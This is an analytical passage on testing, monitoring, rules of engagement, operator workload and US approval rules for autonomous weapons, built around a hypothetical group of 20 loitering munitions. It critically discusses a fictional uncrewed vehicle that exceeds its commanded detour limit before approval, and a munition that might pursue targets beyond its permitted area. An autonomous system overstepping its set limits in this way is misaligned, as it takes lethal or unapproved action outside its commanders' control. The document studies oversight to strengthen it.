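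The guidebook makes a better case for testing after fielding. Evaluation should continue throughout a weapon's life because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. The table of clean sorties supports this. Missions also involve real decoys and traffic, which a test range can only imitate, and the enemy may change tactics after the trials. Delaying fielding also leaves crews with older weapons that may be less accurate.

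One objection to relying on field results is that people under the flight paths become test subjects. The results are also hard to interpret. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, and if the radio link is down, nobody may know what it hit. If a force flies 1,500 sorties without a known error but can confirm the results of only 300, the evidence supports an error rate below 1 in 100, not below 1 in 500. Even that estimate is optimistic if surveillance aircraft mostly visit places that are easy to see.

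Field testing therefore seems justified as an addition to trials that a weapon has already passed, as the guidebook presents it, but it seems a poor substitute for them. Some of this testing can be done without endangering anyone. If the crew arms only six munitions, the other 14 can report every object they would have attacked, and analysts can then check those choices against other pictures.

### What to record

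Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can enter service, the directive requires a monitoring regime that can detect changes in surroundings, data and use that might contribute to failures. For the 20 munitions, a useful record would include:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and box coordinates | A munition flying with unapproved software or outside its tested conditions |
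| Estimated position and likely error | Jamming or false navigation signals |
| Picture and score of each possible target | Near misses, such as a crane lorry that scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.95 |
| Each time the runtime monitor took control | Faults in the search software that the monitor has been correcting |
| State of the radio link and times of operator commands | Abort orders that arrived too late |
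| What surveillance later found at the point of impact | Whether the attack was correct |

Impact destroys a munition's memory, so the munition has to transmit its record beforehand. Jamming can prevent this, and it can also cut off human supervision, so the missions with the least supervision will tend to leave the poorest evidence.

The manual also calls for timely detection of data drift, a change in what the software encounters relative to the data it learned from. Analysts can look for drift without knowing which attacks were right. If 2% of vehicles received low-confidence scores in trials and 6% do in service, something has changed, perhaps the season or the enemy's camouflage. This check will not catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

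### When to test again and who can stop

Under the directive, every change after initial operational testing needs checks that critical safety features still work. The directive calls a system's status, such as searching, diving or circling, its "operating state". The previous section's idea of letting permission to attack expire after three minutes without a radio signal would add a new state, "search but do not attack". Testers would have to examine that state and how the weapon enters and leaves it, including what happens if permission expires halfway through a dive. Changing how a weapon moves from one state to another may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

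Retraining the classifier is harder to handle because it may change any vehicle's score. Strictly, the count of clean sorties then returns to zero. If the developer released a new version every month, 1,497 clean sorties per version would require about 50 a day. A more practical method is to run the old and new versions on the same withheld pictures and simulated missions, then concentrate live trials on cases where they disagree. This greatly reduces the number of flights needed but cannot find mistakes that both versions share. The manual lists a similar technique, differential testing.

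New tests may also be necessary when the software stays the same. The directive requires the services to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. For the munitions, such changes would include a move from desert to snow or a new type of decoy.

The directive names no official with the power to suspend a type of weapon everywhere if it starts to go wrong. A commander can presumably hold a launch but may not know about an error in another region, and the programme manager who does know may have no authority over launches. The directive does require operators to have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and commanders to use the weapon in a manner consistent with its testing. The manual adds that test organisations should support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier software version.

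It would be sensible to let a launch crew stop one launch, a regional commander ground all the munitions in the region, and the programme manager withdraw a software version worldwide. Restarting should need approval from someone more senior than stopping does, so that nobody hesitates to stop. The force could also agree in advance on how many wrong attacks would justify a stop. If the true error rate is 1 in 500, a block of 100 sorties has only a 1.7% chance of containing two or more wrong attacks, so two in one block would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

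Units that do not share reports will often miss such a pattern. If ten units fly 100 sorties each, they should expect two wrong attacks in total, but these will probably happen in different units, and each unit may blame bad luck. In its version of the annual defence bill in June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a central repository for incident reports. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*.

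If the repository held only confirmed wrong attacks, people would learn from it slowly, because such attacks are rare. Near misses are more common, and a dozen crane lorries scoring just below the threshold could prompt a correction before a munition hits one. Crews will report near misses only if doing so does not count against them. The repository would also need the total number of sorties, including those without errors, because three errors in 300 sorties would be alarming, while three in 30,000 would be below the munitions' predicted error rate.

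## Rules of engagement and human supervision

Test results show how a munition behaves under known conditions. A commander must still decide what it may do on a particular mission, and the launch crew must turn that decision into settings and tasks before the first munition takes off.

### What the rules contain

American commanders start from standing rules that the defence secretary approves, then add measures for each operation. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army legal handbook, what a measure can do depends on the level of command. Measures that only the president, the defence secretary or a senior regional commander can approve mostly give permission, for example to use a weapon that is otherwise restricted. Lower commanders can only add restrictions. A brigade commander could therefore shrink the munitions' box, but could not lift a ban imposed at a higher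 level.

The rules permit attacks based on either status or conduct. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or are too sick or wounded to fight. Troops may attack anyone else only in response to a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, so troops have to use judgement.

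Rules of engagement also commonly require positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that an object is a lawful target. A no-strike list names sites that forces may not attack, such as hospitals and places of worship.

*Rules of Engagement* advises commanders to keep tactics and safety procedures out of the rules, because soldiers need room to use their own judgement. But a munition's settings must include those details. The coordinates of its box, for example, would normally be in a separate part of the orders, so the crew has to assemble the settings from several documents, any of which may change overnight. The handbook suggests printing a date on soldiers' pocket cards so that nobody follows old rules. A munition's settings file should be dated for the same reason, and the crew should check the date before launch.

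### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence units also work under a control state, a short order that sets how certain they must be before firing. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Special instructions add details for the mission, such as whether a unit's right of self-defence extends to defending others (US Air Force, *Point Defense of Air Bases*, 2025).

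Weapons free can make sense in a sky without civilian aircraft. In a box with five launchers and 500 other vehicles, it would expose nearly every civilian lorry to attack, because a classifier would not identify them as friendly. Weapons tight is closest to the munitions' normal setting, but it protects civilians only as well as the classifier identifies launchers. Under weapons hold, the munitions would search without attacking. They don't need the usual exception for self-defence, since nobody is aboard.

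If the radio link fails, the three-minute limit on permission to attack puts the munitions on weapons hold automatically.

American doctrine favours delegating the authority to fire to the lowest practical level, but the US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* notes that this may be no lower than a regional control centre when identification is difficult. Munitions that kept attacking under jamming would instead pass the final identification down to the machine.

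### Translating a set of orders

The next table translates an invented set of rules for the 20 munitions, using the limits from earlier sections.

| Rule | Machine setting | Crew or operator task | Commander's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only air-defence launchers of the declared hostile force | Attack only objects that score at least 0.95 as launchers | Check the picture when the link works | Whether any friendly or neutral launchers could be in the box |
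| Attack only inside the box and within 30 minutes of launch | Geofence and clock | Load the coordinates and read them back | The size of the box and the time allowed |
| Attack nothing within 300 m of a house or no-strike site | Exclusion circles | Load the latest list | Whether to ask for an exception |
| Do not launch if recent pictures show more than four crane lorries | None | Count the lorries and hold the launch | Whether to wait or seek a new risk acceptance |
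| Make no more than six attacks | None | Arm only six munitions | The number |
| Hold on order, or after three minutes without contact | Search but do not attack | Send the order | When to give it |
| Other vehicles may be attacked for a hostile act or hostile intent | None; the munitions do not get this permission | Report the vehicle | Whether to send people to deal with it |
| Do not attack anyone who is surrendering | None | Abort if the picture shows a surrender | Whether a surrender is likely during the flight |
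| Do not attack if expected civilian harm would be excessive | Only indirectly, through the box, the circles and the small warhead | Abort if civilians appear | The judgement itself, before launch |

The translation of the first rule is incomplete because a classifier recognises a type of launcher, not its owner. Two sides in a war often use the same equipment, so somebody has to confirm that the box contains no launchers of that type belonging to anyone other than the enemy.

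Hostile intent is hard to translate into instructions for a weapon because it concerns what a person is about to do. Soldiers at a checkpoint can use signs, loudspeakers, barriers and warning shots, and judge a driver's intent from the response. A loitering munition has no comparable way to test intent, and the driver of a lorry speeding towards a launcher may be bringing missiles or trying to get home. It is safer not to permit the munitions to attack in response to hostile acts or intent, although they will then ignore a pickup truck whose passengers are firing at a friendly helicopter.

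Surrender is difficult for an autonomous weapon to recognise because the signs vary and are easy to fake. A crew might wave a shirt, walk away from the launcher or stop shooting. The classifier is trained to recognise vehicles, so it would probably give the launcher the same score whatever the crew did. Engineers could train another classifier to recognise white flags, but an enemy could then fly one from a working launcher. An abandoned launcher would also remain a lawful target, so a munition would need to determine how far away the crew had walked.

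Rules about expected civilian harm are hard to translate into instructions for an autonomous weapon because no sensor can measure the military value of destroying a launcher. The commander has to weigh that value against the expected harm before launching the weapon, assuming the worst situation that could plausibly arise. This may rule out attacks that would have harmed no civilians.

A checklist can make staff less likely to overlook a rule. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of such weapons. Engineers can reword each question as a contract requirement, and commanders can use the same list before an operation. However, a checklist does not make a vague requirement measurable.

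### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to encode such rules in the weapon. With funding from the US Army, he and his colleagues built the "ethical governor", prototype software that could block an attack proposed by a robot's main controller. Like a runtime monitor, it sat between complex software and the controls, but it checked laws and orders as well as physical limits. It worked in these steps:

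1. The main controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It checks every active prohibition, including permanent ones from the law of war and temporary ones from the mission's rules of engagement. If the attack would break one, the governor blocks it.
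4. It checks that at least one order requires the attack. Without such an order, the robot does not fire.
5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least other damage.
6. It compares that damage with the amount allowed for a target of this importance, then permits or blocks the attack.

The governor thus permits an attack only if

(no prohibition is broken) and (at least one order requires it) and (expected damage ≤ allowed damage)

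The robot's confidence in its identification of the target must also meet a threshold that people set before the mission. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule was responsible.

Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype in simulation, using an uncrewed aircraft armed with missiles and bombs. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were gathered at a funeral inside a permitted kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, but the people in the taxi might still have died. It allowed the attack because the target's importance justified limited civilian harm.

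These demonstrations show that software can apply explicit rules to facts it already has. They are weak evidence about combat, because the researchers assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately and used invented figures for weapon damage. The limits on civilian harm were also hypothetical. For a target in the highest of five classes of importance, the software permitted even "high" collateral damage. People had to choose those limits, which is most of the proportionality judgement. On the 20 munitions, the governor would have the same weakness as the runtime monitor, because it would depend on the classifier to identify launchers.

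In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow presents much of this debate as an exchange between Arkin and his critics. The critics question whether machines can perceive well enough to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, and whether applying the law requires an understanding of context that software lacks. Arkin conceded part of the second objection in a paper for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). He wrote that ethical rules are usually abstract, their conditions are imprecise, the action they require may be unclear, and they often conflict.

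Arkin replies that critics should compare the machine with soldiers, not with perfection. A robot need not fire to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. It has no fear or anger, and designers can avoid giving it the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. That tendency may have contributed to an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin wrote that he did not expect robots ever to be perfectly ethical in battle, only more ethical than human soldiers. He favoured a moratorium for the time being, and was "not averse to a ban" if the weapons could not reduce civilian casualties.

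It is right to compare machines with soldiers, but the comparison requires error rates for both doing the same task in the same conditions. A simulation that takes target identification as given cannot provide them. Arkin's point about self-protection is the most persuasive, since a commander can lose a munition without losing a crew. Sparrow thinks the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, though he still finds something ethically wrong with it.

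Later work has gone furthest with rules that are easy to state precisely. Arkin's account for UNODA describes undersea vehicles at the US Naval Postgraduate School that check their plans in advance and monitor for violations during the mission. Researchers tested this approach on searches in which the vehicle had to stay out of prohibited areas. Researchers in Britain have applied formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has a given property, to the software of a simulated civilian aircraft. They used it to check that the software chooses the most ethical plan available under the rules it has been given. Neither project solves the problem of recognising surrender. Arkin estimated in 2017 that battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away", which would mean between 2027 and 2037.

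### How many alerts one operator can judge

Because so much of the rules of engagement is hard to translate into instructions for a machine, the operator's ability to step in matters a great deal, but it is limited. Suppose each of the 20 munitions finds a possible launcher every ten minutes and alerts the operator, who must judge the picture. The operator then gets an alert every 30 seconds on average. If each judgement takes 45 seconds, the operator falls behind from the start.

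Over a 40-minute flight, the munitions raise 80 alerts and the operator judges about 53 of them. An alert raised after ten minutes waits five minutes for the operator to judge it, and one raised near the end of the flight would wait about 20. Even in five minutes, a lorry could drive 3 km.

The share of the operator's time that alerts take up is

ρ = number of munitions × alerts per munition per minute × minutes per judgement

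If ρ is above 1, the queue keeps growing. Even below 1, alerts sometimes arrive close together and have to wait. If they arrive at random and each judgement takes a fixed time S, the long-run average wait is

W = S × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

| Munitions raising alerts | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before a judgement begins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 18 seconds |
| 10 | 75% | 68 seconds |
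| 20 | 150% | Grows throughout the flight |

Arming only six munitions therefore reduces the operator's load as well as capping the damage, provided that the other 14 only record what they find. If two operators could divide the alerts from all 20 without both judging the same vehicle, each would have a load of 75%. Software could also merge alerts about the same vehicle, but if it wrongly merged a launcher with a nearby bus, the operator might see only the launcher.

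The effect of a queue of decisions depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. If the munitions need approval to attack, a late decision lets a launcher escape, but if they attack unless the operator objects, the operator may object too late to prevent deaths.

Under the second arrangement, even an operator with no queue may be too slow. A munition that dives from a height of 600 m at 45 degrees and 30 metres a second hits the ground in about 28 seconds. An operator who needs 45 seconds would reach a decision 17 seconds after impact. The munition would therefore have to circle for about 20 seconds between raising the alert and diving, which would give the launcher more time to move and enemy gunners more time to shoot at it.

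### Approving without checking

An overloaded operator can keep up by spending less time on each alert. At 20 seconds per judgement, one person could handle all 20 munitions with a third of the time to spare. But the operator might then be approving whatever the software proposed, even though the supervision problem would appear to be solved.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. ARI, an American AI policy group, argued in April 2026 that automation bias and short deadlines turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". It cites accidents with the Patriot air-defence missile and research on automated decision aids, which found that people check recommendations less as time pressure grows. This evidence makes the concern credible, but ARI gives no figure for how often weapon crews approve wrong targets. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth,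 Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed machines than in teams where machines directed people, but this preference does not show whether they would notice a machine's mistake.

The best-known wartime example of brief human review is disputed. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, recounts a 2024 report by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli personnel took about 20 seconds to approve a recommendation from Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. Israel's military said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called the published figures "baseless in fact". A short approval time does not by itself prove that nobody checked, because an officer may have studied the target earlier.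 Data on how often officers rejected recommendations, and how often those rejections were correct, would be more informative.

With the same classifier, a larger bias can lead to many more wrong attacks. Suppose one alert in 50 is wrong. If the operator catches nine out of ten wrong alerts, one alert in 500 leads to a wrong attack. If the operator catches only half of them because of trust in the software, one alert in 100 does.

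An armed force could measure how often its crews approve false alerts by adding known ones, such as pictures of crane lorries, to exercises. If operators rejected all of 59 such alerts, testers could be 95% confident that operators approve fewer than one in 20. The false alerts would have to be as rare as real errors, because operators who expect them often will pay unusual attention. If one alert in 50 were false, the test would need 2,950 alerts, which would take about 37 hours to judge at 45 seconds each. That is much cheaper than flying 1,497 clean sorties, and testers could repeat it with tired crews and shorter deadlines.

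### What supervision requires

Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier reviews to list four common elements of "meaningful human control", a phrase that many governments and campaigners use for supervision that really influences the outcome. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to do so. The system must be well tested and predictable, and somebody must be accountable for it throughout its life.

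The operator of the 20 munitions should therefore know which objects the classifier tends to mistake for launchers and what lies around the target. The alert should show the whole scene, not just a close-up of the vehicle and a score of 0.97. The operator also needs permission to refuse an attack without proving that the software is wrong.

The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The commander's legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The article proposes draft procedures for such decisions, including reading the software's confidence and data sources aloud and requiring a second person's approval for riskier strikes. Its suggested questions for the legal officer include whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. The first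 question is especially useful because a high confidence score alone cannot answer it. However, getting independent evidence within 90 seconds may often be impossible, and the commander should then refuse the strike.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that must act without any delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. It bases this partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them.

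Recognising the positions of nearby cars is a different task from judging whether a vehicle seen from above is a launcher or a crane lorry. ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds also does not fit easily with its own description of human control as already meaningless in air-defence engagements that last ten seconds or less. ARI acknowledges that five seconds is necessary for supervision but does not guarantee it.

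A legal minimum would still rule out the worst designs and require commanders to justify exceptions, but the rule would need to specify when the five seconds begin. If they began when the munition raised an alert, they could run out while the operator was looking at another picture. They should begin when the operator opens the alert, and the munition should not attack if the operator makes no decision. The minimum would also be more useful if testers set it for each task. If trained crews need 45 seconds to identify a launcher reliably, a five-second minimum is far too short.

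### Control through earlier orders

Hepworth and colleagues argue that armed forces should rely less on last-second intervention and more on "meaningful human command". Commanders already give subordinates a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, then let them work out the details. Doing the same with machines would let missions continue when a link fails and keep the speed that makes autonomy useful. Hepworth and colleagues credit an earlier version of the idea to the researcher Kate Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives". These set out beforehand what a machine may do in a range of situations, much like the instructions patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

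For the 20 munitions, there is a strong case for giving orders before launch. A commander may then have hours to decide, with a lawyer and a map, whereas the operator has 45 seconds and one picture. Orders given in advance also don't depend on the radio. Their weakness is that nobody can foresee everything that might happen in 40 minutes.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story. A commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this partway through. The researchers present the decision as the initiative a good subordinate would show, but it also reveals a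 danger, because the vehicle exceeded the 5% threshold before the commander had approved the detour.

That may be reasonable for an ambulance, because the soldier could die waiting, but it would be a dangerous precedent for a weapon. A munition that treated its limits the same way might follow a launcher 400 m past the edge of its box because the commander's overall purpose was to destroy launchers. The order in the story also left out what to do if the report failed to arrive.

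Orders for autonomous weapons should therefore separate preferences from limits. A weapon may depart from a preference, such as searching the northern half of the box first, when circumstances change, but it must keep to a limit even if breaking it would help the mission. Each limit should also come with an action for the weapon to take when nobody answers. For the munitions, one such order might be: "If you find a launcher outside the box, record its position and do not attack. If you cannot report it, keep the record and continue searching inside the box." That launcher may escape, but the commander will know before launch that the munitions are not permitted to pursue it.

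## Approval, legal review and waivers

A commander can give such orders only for a weapon that more senior officials have allowed into service. In the United States, the main rules for that decision are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

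Even officials describe this requirement inaccurately. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. An article in War on the Rocks, whose author worked on the 2023 update, calls the supposed requirement a myth, along with the belief that the directive bans some or all autonomous weapons. The official may have been describing current practice, but commanders could change that without violating the directive.

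### What the directive covers

The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, and anything that is not a weapon. If an unarmed drone photographs a launcher and a program then recommends attacking the launcher, the directive covers neither the drone nor the program. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

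A weapon within the directive's scope needs senior approval unless it belongs to one of four exempt groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only equipment;
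- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers.

The ship-defence gun is exempt because it protects its own crew from incoming missiles. The 20 munitions are not exempt, even though they attack equipment and an operator may be watching, because they search enemy territory instead of intercepting an attack. The exemption is for local defence, and searching 36 square kilometres of an enemy valley for launchers is hard to describe that way, even if destroying them protects friendly aircraft.

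A service could avoid review more easily by adding a step in which the operator approves every target. The munitions would then be semi-autonomous, and exempt. If the software also had a mode for attacking without approval when the radio link failed, the exemption should no longer apply, because the directive requires review for weapons that have both kinds of mode. But the exemption depends on how the weapon is "intended" to function, so a service could leave the second mode installed and declare that it did not intend to use it. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, though in practice a menu setting might be all that stops them. Removing the second mode would be much safer than relying on a declaration.

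The weapon's own programme normally has to document that the weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on doubtful cases if a service asks. Its members are all federal employees or serving officers, so outsiders have no part in the decision.

### Two senior reviews

Three officials must approve a non-exempt weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Any one of them can block the weapon. The table shows how the main checks apply to the munitions.

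| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets a commander set the box and time, and an operator abort | Demonstrations show that trained crews can use these controls properly |
| Time and area | The munitions end an attack at a limit or ask the operator | No separate check; testers should have covered it |
| Risks to non-targets | The targeting rules and exclusion circles account for buses, lorries and houses | No separate check |
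| Safety and security | The design reduces failures and resists tampering and hacking | The safeguards are in place, and a monitoring regime can detect changes that might cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials | Trials have assessed performance, and engineers have shown that they can correct the software quickly |
| Training | No separate check | Crews and commanders have training that explains the weapon's limitations |
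| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The third row shows a weakness in the list. Before development, nobody knows how often the munitions will attack the wrong vehicle, so the officials can judge only whether the planners take the danger seriously. By the time of fielding, they have trial results, but the list no longer includes a specific question about non-targets. The testing and legal checks cover many of the same issues, but it would be simple to repeat the question once there is evidence to answer it.

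The first review also comes fairly late. Formal development begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so the programme may already have chosen its sensor, classifier and contractor. Officials who object then have to stop a programme that has already spent money. A weapon the department buys ready-made may need only the second review, since the directive requires both for weapons it will develop and then field.

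The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not set an acceptable error rate. The three officials could therefore approve munitions that err once in 500 sorties or reject ones that err once in 5,000. Their approval would be much more useful to later commanders if it recorded the error rate the officials had in mind.

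At both stages, officials must also check that the weapon's AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. A survey by congressional auditors, which NPR reported in October 2026, suggests that an honest check could be difficult to pass. Of ten officials working on ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey can't show how many weapons would fail. The office that helps teams apply the principles had also filled only three of its ten posts.

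### When a changed weapon needs a new review

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially".

The target set has clearly changed if the officials approved the munitions for attacks on launchers and a commander wants them to attack fuel lorries as well. Moving the munitions from clear daylight to snow should also count as a change. In the trial results given earlier, the error rate was 1 in 5,400 in clear daylight and 1 in 50 in snow, so the munitions would be more than 100 times as likely to make a wrong attack, even though nobody had altered them.

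Retraining is harder to judge. Suppose testers keep 10,000 pictures of vehicles that are not launchers, and the approved classifier mistakes 100 of them for launchers. A retrained version also makes 100 mistakes, but only 40 are on the same pictures. The new version therefore misidentifies 60 vehicles that the old one got right, and the officials would surely want to know if most of those were fire engines. A programme office that compared only the totals would report no substantial change.

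Sending every update to the senior officials would not work either. A developer who released a version each month would need 24 reviews a year, two for each version. The directive also requires engineers to be able to reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, and a slow approval process would discourage them from doing so. A reasonable compromise would be for the original approval to specify which changes are substantial enough to need another review. For the munitions, it might allow retraining without another review as long as the new version did no worse in any tested condition and did not misidentify any type of civilian vehicle that the previous version identified correctly.

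### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require anyone to publish it.

Suppose war breaks out when the munitions have finished their developmental trials but not their operational ones, and enemy launchers are shooting down aircraft. The vice chairman requests a waiver and the deputy secretary grants it. The duties to test the weapon, train its operators and obtain a legal review still apply, because they are in other parts of the directive. But three senior officials no longer have to verify that those duties have been carried out, and without that check they may be neglected under pressure.

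There is a fair case for allowing a waiver. Aircrews may die while officials wait for a meeting, and a review designed for peacetime could block a weapon that would reduce civilian deaths. But it is not clear that the reviews cause most of the delay. At 50 sorties a day, it would take a month to fly the 1,497 error-free sorties needed to support an error rate below 1 in 500, and waiving the reviews would not shorten that testing.

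A waiver could also carry conditions. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, lets agencies make exceptions to a separate rule that can bar certain AI companies from contracts. Those exceptions may last at most a year, and the agency must report each one in writing within 30 days. These terms are stricter than the directive's terms for fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review. A waiver for the munitions could reasonably expire after 90 days, apply to one region, and require the missed review to take place in the meantime. Human Rights Watch has urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

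### Has any weapon been through it?

Little is publicly known about how the senior review has been used. In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the ability to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The exemptions make the first explanation more plausible, because a service can avoid the review by having an operator approve each target, as Anduril's crews reportedly do with the Altius.

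That statement is seven years old and describes the earlier version of the directive. In 2023, after the directive was updated, the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct official statement that it had not.

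Congress may know more than the public does. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires it to send them regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon, so they have little basis for judging how well the reviews work. Publishing the number of approvals, refusals and waivers each year would reveal almost nothing to an enemy.

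### The revision due in September 2026

The Pentagon's leaders pressed for speed in 2026. The January AI strategy promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force", and in June NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Pentagon directives already had to be reviewed every ten years, according to War on the Rocks, so CSIS slightly overstates the change when it calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A yearly review is still a large step, and probably a sensible one for rules about software.

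The 90 days ended on 3 September. The 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, which could contain some of the new rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the timetable within a week in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that accelerated fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the letter also argues that an accident could lead a host country to withdraw basing or overflight rights. An adversary would then have a reason to cause an accident by manipulating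 a hastily fielded weapon. For the munitions, that might mean placing a convincing decoy beside an ally's school. This strategic reason for caution should matter even to officials who care mainly about winning.

The revision need not weaken the directive. NSPM-11 requires the revision to be consistent with a policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a strict reading of that definition, a munition that keeps attacking after its radio link fails is not controllable, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The department could answer that the onboard monitor takes the corrective action. Whether the revision weakens the directive depends on which reading the drafters choose.

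Two November memos show how the pressure for speed reaches the people who approve weapons. The first concerns weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. Completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. It is right to record the risks of delay, but if officials must explain each refusal and nobody keeps a matching record of approvals that went wrong, refusing becomes the riskier choice for their careers.

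The second memo sets deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants Congress to give the command "service-like" authorities, and that the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The 2023 directive mostly separates the services, which develop weapons and submit them for review, from the regional commanders who use them. Special Operations Command already both develops and uses weapons. If the new command did too, the main outside check on it would be the officials who run the senior reviews, and the revised directive should protect their role.

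### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could make some of these rules permanent. The Pentagon can revise or waive its own directive, but it cannot waive a law unless the law allows it.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that is meant to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The same month, Senator Chris Coons published a proposal that would make it official policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The proposal refers to AI capabilities as well as weapons, so it could apply to planning and targeting software that the directive leaves out.

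The bill's effect on the munitions could depend heavily on what "continuous" means. If it means that someone must be able to supervise each munition throughout its flight, attacking without a radio link would be unlawful. The bill would change little if the word means that people oversee the programme from design to withdrawal. Lawmakers should define the word before passing the bill, because otherwise the Pentagon's lawyers will decide what it means.

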